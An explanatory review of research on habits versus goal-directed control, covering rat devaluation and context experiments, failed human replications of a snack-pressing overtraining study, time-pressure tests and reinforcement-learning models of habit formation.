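A larger experiment, with 48 rats, added box C, where the rats had spent time but never pressed a lever. All of the rats took the test in B, and half also took it in A and the other half in C. Devaluation reduced pressing in A (p = 0.019) and in C (p = 0.014), but not significantly in B (p = 0.094). Leaving B, where the habit had formed, was apparently enough to restore goal-directed control.

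These experiments provide good evidence that the rats were goal-directed in boxes A and C, but weaker evidence that they behaved differently in B. Finding a significant effect in one box but not in another does not show that the effects differ, and no direct comparison in either experiment found a significant difference between boxes. With more rats, the reduction in B might have become significant too.

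An earlier experiment from the same laboratory partly conflicts with this finding. In 2015, Thrailkill and Bouton moved overtrained rats to a neutral box and found that they pressed less there, but the rats with an aversion to the food pressed no less than the others. The move had weakened the habit without making the rats goal-directed. Recent work on mice suggests that different brain circuits are responsible for forming a habit and for how much an animal performs it. Kyoto University's *Unraveling the mysteries of habit formation* (2026) describes one pathway between areas of the cortex that weakens as a behaviour becomes habitual, and another, from the cortex to the striatum, that controls how much the mouse then performs it. The researchers could promote habit formation or change the amount of responding separately by manipulating these pathways.

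Gremel and Costa showed in 2013 that a mouse can press a lever as a goal-directed action in one place and as a habit in another. But they had trained the mice on a ratio schedule where the pressing was goal-directed and on an interval schedule where it was habitual. The mice had learned something different in each place, so the result does not show that a change of surroundings can undo a habit.

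### Suppressed or erased

Bouton concludes that habit learning suppresses goal-directed control without erasing it. On his account, an overtrained rat still knows what pressing produces, but its habit suppresses that knowledge in the situation where the habit formed. Elsewhere the habit is not triggered, and the rat again presses according to how much it wants the food. Unexpected food might restore goal-directed control by making a familiar situation seem different, or by drawing the rat's attention back to its own behaviour.

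Perez and Dickinson's model, as Bouton describes it, assumes that a rat loses its goal-directed knowledge as the habit forms. Another possibility is that the habit only suppresses this knowledge. A devaluation test in the training box can't distinguish the two accounts, since the rat ignores devaluation under either. But if something interrupts the habit, a rat that has lost the knowledge has to press and earn food again before it can respond to devaluation, while a rat whose knowledge was only suppressed should need no new training.

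The unexpected meal in the home cage is better evidence against erasure than the session in which pressing earned an unexpected food. Rats in that session might have relearned what pressing does as they pressed and earned food, but the rats fed in the home cage had no access to a lever between the end of training and the test. Erasure is also hard to reconcile with the finding that rats were goal-directed in box C, where pressing had never produced anything. A separate memory of what pressing did in box A, left intact by training in box B, would not explain that finding. Bouton thinks the model needs significant modification to account for such results.

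Overtrained rats and mice become sensitive to devaluation again when researchers silence parts of their brains during the test. This is the strongest support from other laboratories for the view that habits do not replace goal-directed learning. In *Making and breaking habits*, Handel (2024) reaches the same conclusion from a review of animal studies. Moore, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing abrupt transitions from goal-directed to habitual behavior*, report that mice switch to habitual control suddenly. This is easier to explain if one kind of control takes over from another than if the habit gradually overwrites what the animal knew, although it doesn't prove that the earlier knowledge survives.

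### When the habit comes back

Habits can also be suppressed. Steinfeld trained 16 rats in box A for long enough to produce a habit, devalued the pellets for some of them, and then let all the rats press without reward in box B for four sessions, until they had largely stopped. Back in box A, they pressed much more. Rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed about as much as those without, even though they still refused nearly all the pellets. The habit had survived both the devaluation and the unrewarded sessions.

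Where the rats go next affects whether pressing returns as a habit or as a goal-directed action. Bouton describes later experiments in which rats formed a habit in one box, stopped pressing in a second, and were then moved to a third. They started pressing again there too, but as a goal-directed action.

A habit may also come back just because time has passed. When Steinfeld's overtrained rats first pressed in box B, those with the aversion pressed less than the others, so the move seemed to have made them goal-directed. By the next day their pressing had risen and no longer differed significantly from that of the other rats. Steinfeld suggests that the habit had recovered by itself overnight. Only eight rats had the aversion, and the rise was not quite significant (p = 0.062), so the recovery is not yet established and needs further tests.

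In *Resurgence of goal‐directed actions and habits* (2024), Fujimaki and colleagues found that an extinguished habit can return as a goal-directed action. Rats pressed a lever for one food for 4 or 16 sessions. A devaluation test confirmed that the shorter training had produced a goal-directed action and the longer training a habit. The rats then earned a second food on another lever while the first lever paid nothing. When the second lever also stopped paying, both groups went back to pressing the first. This time, devaluation reduced pressing even in the rats that had shown a habit. The researchers suggest that habits depend on their original context, or that learning to earn a new food had restored goal-directed control. Either explanation would fit the Vermont results.

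In a later review, *Habit and persistence*, Bouton (2024) finds little evidence that habits are permanent. But a rat that responds to devaluation in a new box, or just after a surprise, may still have its habit. To find out whether the habit has gone, researchers would need to retest the rat later, in the place where the habit formed and with nothing unusual happening beforehand. An AI system that drops a learned routine during an unfamiliar test might likewise resume it in its training setting.

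## People tested after short and long training

Overtrained rats and mice often keep pressing levers for food they no longer want. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported the first laboratory evidence that longer training also makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Larger studies have since failed to reproduce this result.

### Pressing buttons for snacks

The 31 volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons to earn a sweet snack and a savoury one. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023) later repeated the task, so they describe it in detail in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*. An abstract image appeared for 20 or 40 seconds with a sign showing which button to press. Each image always went with the same button and the same snack. People could press as often as they liked, but rewards came on an interval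 schedule. Every second there was a one in ten chance that a reward would become available, and the next press collected it. The screen then showed a picture of the snack, and people received the snack itself later.

One group had two eight-minute sessions on a single day. The other had 12 sessions over three days, or about an hour and a half of practice. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, returned to the scanner and did the task for three minutes without earning anything. People with one day of training pressed less for the snack they had filled up on, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

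The scans seemed to fit the animal research. In the three-day group, the images triggered more activity in the posterior putamen as training went on. This area is the likely human counterpart of the dorsolateral striatum, which rats need to form habits. But de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) note in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that it was unclear whether the activity was related to people's insensitivity to devaluation.

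The groups were also small, with 16 and 15 people. De Wit and colleagues calculated that if the effect was as large as it looked, a replication would need only 16 people in total. They recruited more because small studies tend to overestimate effects.

### Larger studies find no effect of training

Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues ran five experiments, each designed to have at least 24 people per group. None showed that longer training made people more habitual.

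Two of the experiments trained people to avoid something unpleasant. In one, 74 students at Cambridge pressed a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist. A square on the left or right of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. Some students practised twice with each warning and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist would receive no more shocks. A student with a habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist, but the students who had practised more were no more likely to do so.

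That experiment was a weak test of overtraining, because even the longer training took place on one day. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* found no effect of giving people five times as many training trials, but it too used a single session. De Wit's last two experiments are more informative, because they used Tricomi's snack task and compared one day of training with three.

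Those two replications took place outside a scanner and differed from the original in other details, so a consortium of four laboratories tried again with many more people. *Determining the effects of training duration* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 306 people in five samples, with the main analysis registered in advance. In every sample, people pressed less for the snack they had filled up on, but the amount of training made no significant difference to this reduction in any sample (p-values from 0.24 to 0.66).

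The consortium also combined its results with those of earlier studies that used the same task, including Tricomi's, for a total of 402 people. The standardized effect of devaluation was 0.54 after one day of training and 0.41 after three. The difference is in the direction Tricomi found, but it could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.23). Three days of training may still have a small effect, but one as large as Tricomi's now looks unlikely.

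The remaining possible explanation was that Tricomi's volunteers had been tested in a scanner. Scanners are noisy, unfamiliar and sometimes stressful, and any of these conditions might encourage habits. Anxious people may also avoid scanner studies, so Tricomi's sample may have been unusually calm. Gera and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a scanner with 123 people, about four times the original number. Two of the original researchers worked on the study. The length of training again made no significant difference to the effect of devaluation (p = 0.567).

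The brain result did not clearly replicate either. Activity in the putamen as a whole fell during training, although it showed signs of rising near the spot Tricomi had identified (p = 0.059). Gera and colleagues conclude that the original behavioural result was either a false positive or due to an unknown difference between the studies.

### Did habits form within a day?

The simplest reading of these results is that people stay goal-directed after three days of practice. Pool and Gera suggest instead that many of their participants had formed a habit on the first day.

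They base this on how much each person's behaviour changed. Pool and colleagues gave everyone a score:

Adaptation score = (change in pressing for the valued snack) − (change in pressing for the devalued snack)

Suppose someone presses twice a second for both snacks before devaluation. Afterwards, they still press twice a second for the valued snack but only once every two seconds for the other. Their score is 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5. A person acting out of habit should press equally for both snacks throughout and so score zero.

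The scores fell into two clusters. Of the 306 people, 94 had clearly adapted to the devaluation and 212 had adapted little or not at all, so the average reduction in pressing came mainly from a minority. Gera and colleagues found a similar split, with slightly more than half of their participants showing little change.

If most people already had a habit after 16 minutes of training, two more days could not add much. The task would then produce habits too quickly to show how they develop. Pool and Gera both point out that the task uses an interval schedule, which tends to produce habits quickly in rodents.

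Pool and colleagues also looked for people who might take longer to form a habit. Among the 199 who had completed questionnaires on stress, anxiety and impulsivity, those with low levels of worry, anxiety and isolation showed the effect that Tricomi had reported, with sensitivity to devaluation after one day of training and less after three. People with high levels seemed insensitive after a single day. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and later studies have given it only weak support. Gera and colleagues found a similar but non-significant pattern (p = 0.059), and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found no sign of it in 105 people, although their measure of stress combined the questionnaires somewhat differently.

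Vázquez-Millán and colleagues doubt that habits form this fast. They argue that habits save effort in stable situations, but that a person who formed them within minutes would behave rigidly in situations that were about to change. They add that a habit practised for three days should still be stronger than one practised for a quarter of an hour, so a good test should show a difference. The first argument is about when forming habits would be useful, and people may not form them that way. The second is stronger, but it assumes the test can distinguish a strong habit from a moderate one.

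A more basic problem is that researchers can't tell from an adaptation score near zero why somebody kept pressing. Gera and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have had their own reasons to continue, such as preferring pressing a button to sitting idle. Ignoring the sign to press might even have taken more mental effort than obeying it.

### Losing money instead of feeling full

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues proposed that many of the apparent habits came from people who still wanted the snack. If so, these apparent habits should become rarer when the devaluation is more convincing. To test this, they replaced the snacks with money.

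Students at the University of Málaga pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each of which added the same amount to their final payment of up to €15. The analysis covered 55 students who trained for one day and 52 who trained for three. After training, a message announced a crisis and warned that one of the two rewards, such as gold, would reduce their money from then on. The students then did the task again without seeing any rewards.

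Both groups pressed far less for the picture that now meant a loss, and three days of training did not significantly weaken this effect (p = 0.166). A statistical comparison favoured the explanation without a training effect only slightly, by 1.6 to 1, so the study doesn't rule out a small one. But the scores gave no hint that longer training had made people more habitual. The proportion of students who adapted only a little was lower after three days than after one:

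| Study | How the reward lost value | Little adaptation after one day | Little adaptation after three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool and colleagues | Eating the snack until full | 101 of 149 (68%) | 111 of 157 (71%) |
| Gera and colleagues | Eating the snack until full | 33 of 60 (55%) | 36 of 57 (63%) |
| Vázquez-Millán and colleagues | Losing money | 24 of 55 (44%) | 12 of 52 (23%) |

These percentages understate the difference between money and snacks, because each study divided its participants according to its own range of scores. Most students in the less adaptive cluster of the money study had still reduced their pressing for the devalued picture. Their average score was about the same as that of people the earlier studies had classed as sensitive to devaluation. A few had never pressed for it during the test, but were put in the wrong cluster because they had pressed so rarely during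 training that their scores could hardly change.

The drop from 44% to 23% was statistically significant (p = 0.041) and is hard to reconcile with the idea that habits had already reached their maximum on the first day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that the students with more practice understood the task better and were less confused by the announcement.

The researchers had expected a single cluster of goal-directed people but found two. They also did not include a comparison group that ate snacks, so the difference from earlier studies could have come from the type of reward or from the explicit announcement, which may have prompted people to think about what they were doing.

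The researchers also checked whether people who seemed habitual still liked the devalued reward. In the money study, students who rated the two pictures more similarly after the announcement also changed their behaviour less (a rank correlation of 0.32). When the researchers reanalyzed the earlier data, they likewise found that people reduced their pressing for the snack less when it had lost less of its appeal compared with the other one, with correlations of 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. How much people's hunger had fallen made no difference. This makes sense, because somebody can be full and still fancy a piece of chocolate.

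Since people gave their ratings before the test, they can't have been justifying how they had just behaved. But the correlations are weak, and the largest accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people. A single rating is a crude measure of how much someone wants a snack, so the true relationship may be stronger. Even so, the ratings show only that incomplete devaluation explains some of the apparent habits.

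Other experiments support the idea that satiating people is a poor way to devalue rewards. Hogarth and Chase found that smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted still worked for cigarettes, presumably because they knew they would want them later. Eder and Dignath found that devaluation has less effect when people can take the reward home, as they could in Tricomi's experiment.

Incomplete devaluation does not by itself explain why Tricomi's two groups differed, since both ate the snack in the same way. To explain the difference, devaluation must have worked less well in the three-day group, which could have happened by chance with so few people in each group.

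### When pressing costs rewards

If people's appetites make devaluation unreliable, a contingency test might reveal habits more clearly because it doesn't change how desirable the reward is. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used this test in three preregistered experiments with 50, 57 and 147 students, reported in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

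The students saw simple shapes, each with its own key, and could respond once per second to win coins. During training, pressing paid out 60% of the time and not pressing never paid. Over three days, each student practised with one shape for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for only six. In the test, pressing still paid out 60% of the time, but not pressing now paid out 90% of the time, so ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, went from 0.6 to −0.3. A student who pressed every second in a test block would win about 72 times, compared with about 108 for one who never pressed.

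The students adjusted equally well to both shapes. In the first experiment, they responded in about 90% of seconds during training. In the test, this fell to 38% for the heavily practised shape and 36% for the other. The data were about seven times as likely if extra training made no difference as if it made people more persistent. In the second experiment, the ratio was similar, at about six to one.

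A weakness of the comparison between shapes was that every student was tested on both, so adjusting to the first reversal might have helped with the second. When Molinero and colleagues looked only at the first shape each student was tested on, they found weak evidence of a habit in the first experiment (p = 0.062). They designed the third experiment to be large enough to detect an effect of that size, but did not find one (p = 0.38).

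Some students kept pressing in the test. After each block, the researchers asked how far pressing had produced or prevented the reward, and those who kept pressing tended to still think it helped. Molinero and colleagues argue that these students were pursuing the reward under a mistaken belief. Similarly, people tested with snacks may have kept pressing because the researchers had not stopped them wanting the snacks.

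Having experienced a reversal before may have helped people notice a later one. In the first and third experiments, the students had already experienced a reversal on the first day, with a third shape. In the second experiment they had not, and they still pressed in about 62% of seconds during the test. On average, they barely noticed that pressing had become harmful. This was equally true of both shapes, so the amount of practice did not explain it.

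According to Molinero and colleagues, *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* also found no increase in persistence after four days of training. The contingency changed often during that training, which may have kept participants alert. Molinero and colleagues avoided most such changes and still found no effect.

They also criticize tests in which pressing becomes less useful but still helps. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, patients pressed more than other people mainly in blocks of this kind. But when pressing costs nothing, it makes sense to continue as long as ΔP is above zero. Persistence reduces what a person earns only when ΔP is negative.

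### Too little time to think

All of these tests let people respond at their own pace, but a 2019 experiment by Hardwick, Forrence, Krakauer and Haith did not. As Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe it, people learned to give a different response to each of four stimuli, and practised either in one session or over four days. The researchers then changed the correct responses for two of the stimuli and controlled how long people had to prepare each response.

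When people had only about 300 to 600 milliseconds to respond, those who had practised for four days made more habitual errors (giving the response that used to be correct) than those who had practised once. With more time, the difference between the groups disappeared.

Comparing fast and slow answers rules out the explanation that people had forgotten the new rule or never understood it, since they would then have made mistakes even with plenty of time. Time pressure makes everyone less accurate, but both groups faced it, so it can't by itself explain why people gave the old response more often after longer practice. The people with four days of practice knew the right answer and could give it, but they needed more time to avoid giving the old one first.

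*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports the same pattern on a slower timescale. People switched between two sets of learned behaviours, and those who had overtrained on one set were biased towards it when they answered within about half a second to a second. The bias had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds.

Habits can also slow people who give the right answer. Molinero and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Luque and colleagues trained people for three days and then devalued an outcome. People switched to the better response, but when they had to answer within half a second, switching slowed them down more after longer training. When they had four seconds to answer, longer training had no such effect. The researchers would have missed the habit if they had recorded only which response people chose.

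Hardwick's experiment changed which response was correct rather than devaluing an outcome. It shows that a stimulus can trigger an old response that no longer works, but it doesn't directly test whether people would keep working for something they no longer want. Rafei and colleagues (2025) report that devaluing an outcome and changing the correct response give different results under time pressure.

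### Habits that people usually override

The time-pressure experiments suggest that the earlier studies may have failed to detect habits that people had formed in three days of training. People may have overridden those habits in the test because they had time to remember that the snack was no longer appealing or that the gold now cost them money. A self-paced test records only the response a person settles on. If people nearly always override their habits when they have time to think, those with a strong habit and those with none will respond the same way.

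When researchers silence part of an overtrained rodent's brain, they uncover knowledge about the outcome that the habit had been suppressing. Rushing a well-practised person has almost the opposite effect, revealing a habit that the person's knowledge had been suppressing. In both cases the behaviour depends on which kind of control is stronger at that moment, and the weaker one can still be present. It therefore matters whether an AI system that can reason before acting does so each time it begins a learned routine.

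The type of test probably matters as well as the time available. The snack, money and coin experiments only required people to stop pressing, whereas Hardwick's required them to replace one response with another. Du and Haith (2025) found that, with practice, the choice of response becomes habitual more readily than the decision to respond at all. People may therefore find it fairly easy to stop a practised action but harder to replace it with another.

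An experiment that shows no habit is not necessarily missing one. If persistence counts as a habit and stopping counts as a habit overridden, no self-paced experiment could show that people had not formed one. Adding time pressure to the tasks that showed no habit would be a better approach. For future contingency tests, Molinero and colleagues suggest paying people a bonus for fast responses or setting a time limit.

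Stress might also weaken deliberate control. In some experiments, people ignored devaluation more after a stressful experience, such as holding an arm in icy water. But when Buabang and colleagues made food taste unpleasant instead of relying on satiety, stressed and unstressed people both rejected it. In most stress experiments, people also train for only one session and aren't compared with people who trained even less, so it's hard to tell habits from ordinary mistakes.

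The same ambiguity affects research on patients. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder and other compulsive conditions often do poorly on devaluation tests, and some researchers take this as a sign that they form habits too readily. But if longer training doesn't change healthy people's results, the tests may not measure the strength of habits. De Wit and colleagues think patients' poor results more likely reflect weak goal-directed control.

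Three days in a laboratory may also be too little practice. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg point out that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, in familiar surroundings and with spaced practice. Laboratory experiments usually pack the training into a few long sessions. Gera and colleagues moved the task to people's phones and report that it produced habits. Molinero and colleagues consider phone-based methods promising but want more evidence that they are reliable. They also note that, in earlier work, extending training from a few days to several weeks did not make habits much more visible, which suggests that more practice alone may not be enough.

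## Simulated learners and why stored responses persist

A habit depends on something an animal stored during training, but the animal's behaviour doesn't directly show what it stored. Researchers can choose what a simulated learner stores and then see whether it behaves like a rat or a person. In some models a habit stores how rewarding an action has been, while in others it stores only how often the learner has performed the action, or which action comes next.

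Suppose a simulated learner presses a lever that always produces a pellet worth 1, and resting is worth 0. The pellet's value falls to −1 while the learner is away from the lever. The learner can then press the lever again, but pressing no longer produces pellets.

### Planning and cached values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, based their model on two methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward. One is planning, also called model-based learning. A planner stores what each action leads to and works out the action's value when it needs it:

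value of pressing = P(pellet | press) × current value of a pellet

Before devaluation this is 1 × 1 = 1. Afterwards it is 1 × (−1) = −1. Resting is then better, so the learner stops pressing at the first opportunity, without having to earn a bad pellet first.

The other method, model-free learning, stores only a cached value for each action. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the standard rule for updating it. For a single action followed at once by its reward, the rule reduces to:

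Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

Here Q is the cached value, r is the reward that followed the action, and η is the learning rate. After long training Q is about 1. Devaluing the pellet does not change Q, because the learner updates Q only after pressing. In the extinction test r is 0, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each press reduces Q by a tenth of its current value. After n presses Q is about 0.9^n, or about 0.35 after ten. A learner whose pellets have not been devalued follows the same curve, so the test shows no difference between the two learners.

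If pressing delivered the devalued pellets, r would be −1 and Q after n presses would be 2 × 0.9^n − 1, which falls below zero after seven presses. Devaluation therefore leaves a cached value unchanged only until the learner acts and experiences the result.

Some learners combine features of both methods. Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor representation, which caches predictions about future situations but keeps their rewards separate. In the example, the learner would store the prediction that pressing leads to a pellet and multiply it by the pellet's current value, so it would stop pressing straight after devaluation. But if someone disconnected the lever, the stored prediction would be wrong until the learner relearned it. A learner can therefore pass a devaluation test using stored predictions and still adapt slowly in a contingency test.

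### Using the more reliable estimate

In Daw's model, planning and caching run in parallel, and each estimates an action's value and how uncertain that estimate is. The learner uses the less uncertain estimate.

Planning works better early in training because it makes fuller use of each experience. Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then visit a food tray. After one success, a planner can connect the press to the pellet. A caching learner updates the value of pressing from the cached value of visiting the tray, which starts at zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first pellet raises the value of visiting the tray to 0.1 and leaves the value of pressing at zero. The second pellet raises the value of pressing to only 0.01.

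With practice, the cached values become more accurate, until planning is at a disadvantage. Daw and colleagues assume that each step of a plan adds some error, because a brain can't search every possible path, while recalling a cached value adds almost none. Some uncertainty always remains in both estimates because the learner gives less weight to old experience in case the task has changed.

These assumptions were enough to produce the overtraining effect. In the average of 250 simulated runs, caching took control of the lever press as training continued, and devaluation then stopped affecting pressing. Planning kept control of visits to the tray, which are only one step from the food. It also kept control of pressing in a task with two actions and two foods, where the learner had less experience of each action. Rats with two levers also tend to stay goal-directed. The evidence from rats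 about tray visits is weaker, because the effect in the experiment that Daw and colleagues used for comparison was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups.

Devaluation doesn't return control to planning in this model, because it leaves the uncertainty of the cached value unchanged. That uncertainty reflects past experience with the lever, and the pellet was devalued away from the lever. Suppose planning estimates the value of pressing at −1 with a variance of 0.02, and the cached value is 1 with a variance of 0.01. The learner keeps pressing because it uses the value with the lower variance.

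Some rats have to taste a devalued food again before they work less for it. The usual explanation is that tasting teaches the rat what the food is now worth. Based on their model, Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the rat already has that information, and that tasting the food makes planning more certain, so planning rather than caching controls the rat's behavior. If so, rats with a disabled caching system shouldn't need to taste the food again.

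### Weighing the cost of planning

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed that an animal plans only when a better decision is worth the time. Their learner keeps a range of possible values for each action and uses it to estimate how much it would gain, on average, from knowing the true value. It plans if:

expected gain from knowing the true value > average reward per second × seconds spent planning

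Suppose resting is worth 0.4 for certain, and pressing is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Pressing has the higher average, 0.5, so the learner would press. If planning showed that pressing was worth 0, the learner would rest instead and gain 0.4. The chance of this is one in two, so the information is worth 0.2. If planning takes half a second and the learner normally earns 0.1 a second, it gives up 0.05 by planning. This is less than 0.2, so planning is worthwhile. After long training, the chance that pressing is worthless might be one in twenty. The information would then be worth only 0.02, and the learner would press without planning.

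Keramati and colleagues simulated 40 or 240 training trials before lowering the value of the food from 1 to −1. After 40 trials, the learner was still planning, and its chance of pressing dropped at once to 50%, the same as for the alternative action. In the 240-trial simulation, the learner had stopped planning after about 100 trials, so devaluation caused no sudden change in pressing.

But the habit did not last through the extinction test. As rewards stopped, the learner's average reward fell, so it gave up less by spending time planning. The cached values of the two actions also moved closer together, which made it more useful to know which was better. Eventually the learner started planning again and pressed less. An animal still getting plenty of reward from other sources would have less reason to resume planning.

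When two levers earned equally valuable foods, the learner kept planning even after 240 trials, because it was never clear which lever was better. The model predicts that a habit will form if one food is clearly preferable. In Daw's model, the difference in value doesn't have this effect, so an experiment with two unequal foods could help decide between the two models.

Keramati and colleagues cite the behaviour of rats in mazes as evidence that planning takes time. At a junction, rats often pause and look each way before choosing. They do this much less after extensive training. That supports the idea that deliberation gives way to something faster, but it doesn't show that rats weigh whether deliberating is worth the time, as the model assumes. The model also treats planning as perfectly accurate, which Keramati and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic when the rules of a task have just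 changed.

### Habits that store only repetition

In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that habits contain no values. The idea goes back more than a century to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. His law of effect holds that animals repeat actions that have led to reward. According to *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, he also proposed a law of exercise, which holds that people tend to repeat what they have done before, rewarded or not. In a separate book chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that many psychologists since then have also thought of habits this way.

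Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, use the equation from the 2019 model:

H ← H + α(a − H)

H is habit strength, α is the learning rate, and a is 1 if the learner performs the action and 0 if it doesn't. Starting from zero, H reaches 1 − (1 − α)^n after n performances in a row. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.04, which gives a strength of about 0.80 after 40 performances and almost 1 after 240. The 2019 model used much lower rates, such as 0.001, and needed around 6,000 trials to build a full habit.

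Reward doesn't appear in the equation, so a press that earns nothing strengthens the habit as much as one that earns food. If H is 0.9 and α is 0.1, an unrewarded press raises H to 0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.91. A press that delivers a sickening pellet has the same effect. H falls only when the learner does something else, losing a tenth of its value each time, so about 35% is left after ten such occasions. A cached value loses the same proportion after ten unrewarded presses.

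If the learner presses on a fraction p of occasions, H changes by α(p − H) on average and so settles at p. If the habit alone determined behaviour, p would always equal H, so the average change would be zero and the habit would have no tendency to fade. The learner would give it up only if something else interrupted it, such as a goal-directed system that competes for control.

The equation also suggests why animals with two levers stay goal-directed. If they press each lever half the time, neither habit's strength can rise much above 0.5. When Zhang and colleagues simulated this arrangement, both habits reached about 0.5, and devaluing one food sharply reduced pressing for it even after extensive training.

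Zhang and colleagues doubt that a separate process in the brain decides between planning and habit. In their model, both contribute to a single decision. A strong habit gives an action a head start, and the learner's goals determine how quickly its preference for each action grows. The learner performs the action whose preference reaches a threshold first. This fits the finding that people are more likely to give a practised but wrong response when they have to answer quickly.

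The researchers simulated 500 learners whose presses earned food 60% of the time. Devaluation sharply reduced pressing after 40 training trials but had little effect after 240. The change came at about 170 trials, but that number depends on α, the rate at which habits grow in the simulation. With α above 0.15, 40 trials were enough to make the learners insensitive to devaluation. The simulation shows that the mechanism can produce an overtraining effect, but it can't predict how much training a real animal would need.

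Some evidence suggests that repetition equations describe everyday behaviour. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, encouraged people to brush their teeth twice a day and tracked their brushing with motion sensors on their toothbrushes for about three weeks. They used such an equation to calculate each person's habit strength from past brushing. In studies of 40 and 79 people, this calculated strength predicted later brushing better than people's own ratings of their habits. In the larger study, it also did better than counting how often they had brushed. But brushing presumably stayed worthwhile throughout, so the studies can't show whether the habit depended on reward.

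### Habits as action sequences

In *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2012) propose that habits are chains of actions that an animal has learned to perform as a unit. At first, the animal acts, checks the result and chooses what to do next. With practice, the pauses and stray movements disappear, and each action leads directly to the next.

People do something similar in a standard laboratory task in which they press the key that matches an asterisk's position on a screen. If the positions follow a repeating pattern, people can learn to press the keys in order without relying on each new asterisk. Brain recordings suggest that rodents also treat a series of actions as a unit. Jin and Costa trained animals to make a fixed number of lever presses for food, and found neurons in the dorsolateral striatum that changed their activity at the first or last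 press.

In the lever example, the chain might be three presses and a visit to the food tray. If the learner found out after the first press that the pellets were bad, it would still make the other two presses and visit the tray, because it could not choose a new action until the chain ended.

Action chains explain why an animal might finish a sequence it has started, but not why overtrained rats keep pressing for minutes in a test that begins after the food has lost its value. In Dezfouli and Balleine's account, a rat uses planning to select whole chains as well as single actions. If it used the food's new value each time it planned, it shouldn't start the chain. Either something other than planning must restart the chain, or the rat must evaluate the chain without considering the food.

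Balleine and Dezfouli describe an experiment in which a cue seems to have prompted an action in this way. Rats alternated between two actions, each of which earned a different food, so the first food always came just before the second action. Once the rats had stopped responding, the experimenters gave them the first food for free. This prompted them to perform the second action, even if the free food had been devalued. But in a related experiment, rats responded less vigorously when the food earned by the prompted action had been devalued. A cue can therefore bring an action to mind regardless of the cue's value, but the rat may still consider the expected result before acting.

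Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, also tested the theory that habits are chains of actions on people, who had to make two choices in a row. The results favoured this theory, which predicts that a habitual first choice will tend to bring a habitual second choice with it. If people instead consulted a cached value at each stage, the first choice should make no such difference to the second.

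A well-practised sequence isn't necessarily a habit, though. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, rats learned a sequence of five responses for sugar pellets. Some then practised it once a day and others twice a day for ten days. A devaluation test then showed no evidence of a habit. The rats could evidently perform a complicated routine while still taking its outcome into account.

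### Longer training in neural networks

Most of these models choose between a few actions in a simple task. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot that steered through a T-shaped maze using camera images. It had to learn how to see and move, as well as which exit to choose.

The robot's neural network produces two "intentions" at each step. The habitual one depends on what the robot sees, and the goal-directed one also depends on an image of the place it is trying to reach. The robot combines them, giving more weight to the one with less variance:

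combined intention = (w₁ × habit + w₂ × goal) / (w₁ + w₂), where each weight w is 1 / variance

Suppose the habit points left (−1) and the goal is on the right (+1). If the variances are 0.25 for the habit and 1 for the goal, the weights are 4 and 1. The combined intention is (−4 + 1) / 5 = −0.6, so the robot goes left. If the habit's variance were 4, its weight would be 0.25 and the result would be +0.6, so the robot would go right. This rule is similar to Daw's, except that the less reliable estimate keeps some influence.

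The robots trained with the larger reward at the left exit for 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps. A step is a single movement, and each trial lasted at most 60 steps. The researchers then removed the left reward, updated the robot's memory of it and made the right exit its goal. They repeated the experiment 50 times for each length of training and looked at the first two trials after the change. Robots with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training chose the right exit significantly more often than before, but the increase was less clear after 160,000 or 320,000 steps. Some robots set off to the left and then turned round.

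When the robots went on learning, those with longer training also took longer to adapt fully. Their habits became less certain after the change, so they relied more on the goal-directed intention, but that intention was also slow to adapt. Han and colleagues suggest that the training method may be responsible, because it penalizes differences between the two intentions. Long practice might therefore make planning less flexible as well as strengthen the habit. This can't happen in the other models, because they treat planning as a separate process that the habit can override but not alter.

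Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, also use a penalty to link habit to more flexible control. One of their two neural networks learns a simple default policy that captures the most frequent behaviour. The other chooses the action but is penalised for departing from the default. In a navigation task, removing the flexible network left an agent that always went to its most frequent destination, even when a signal indicated a different one.

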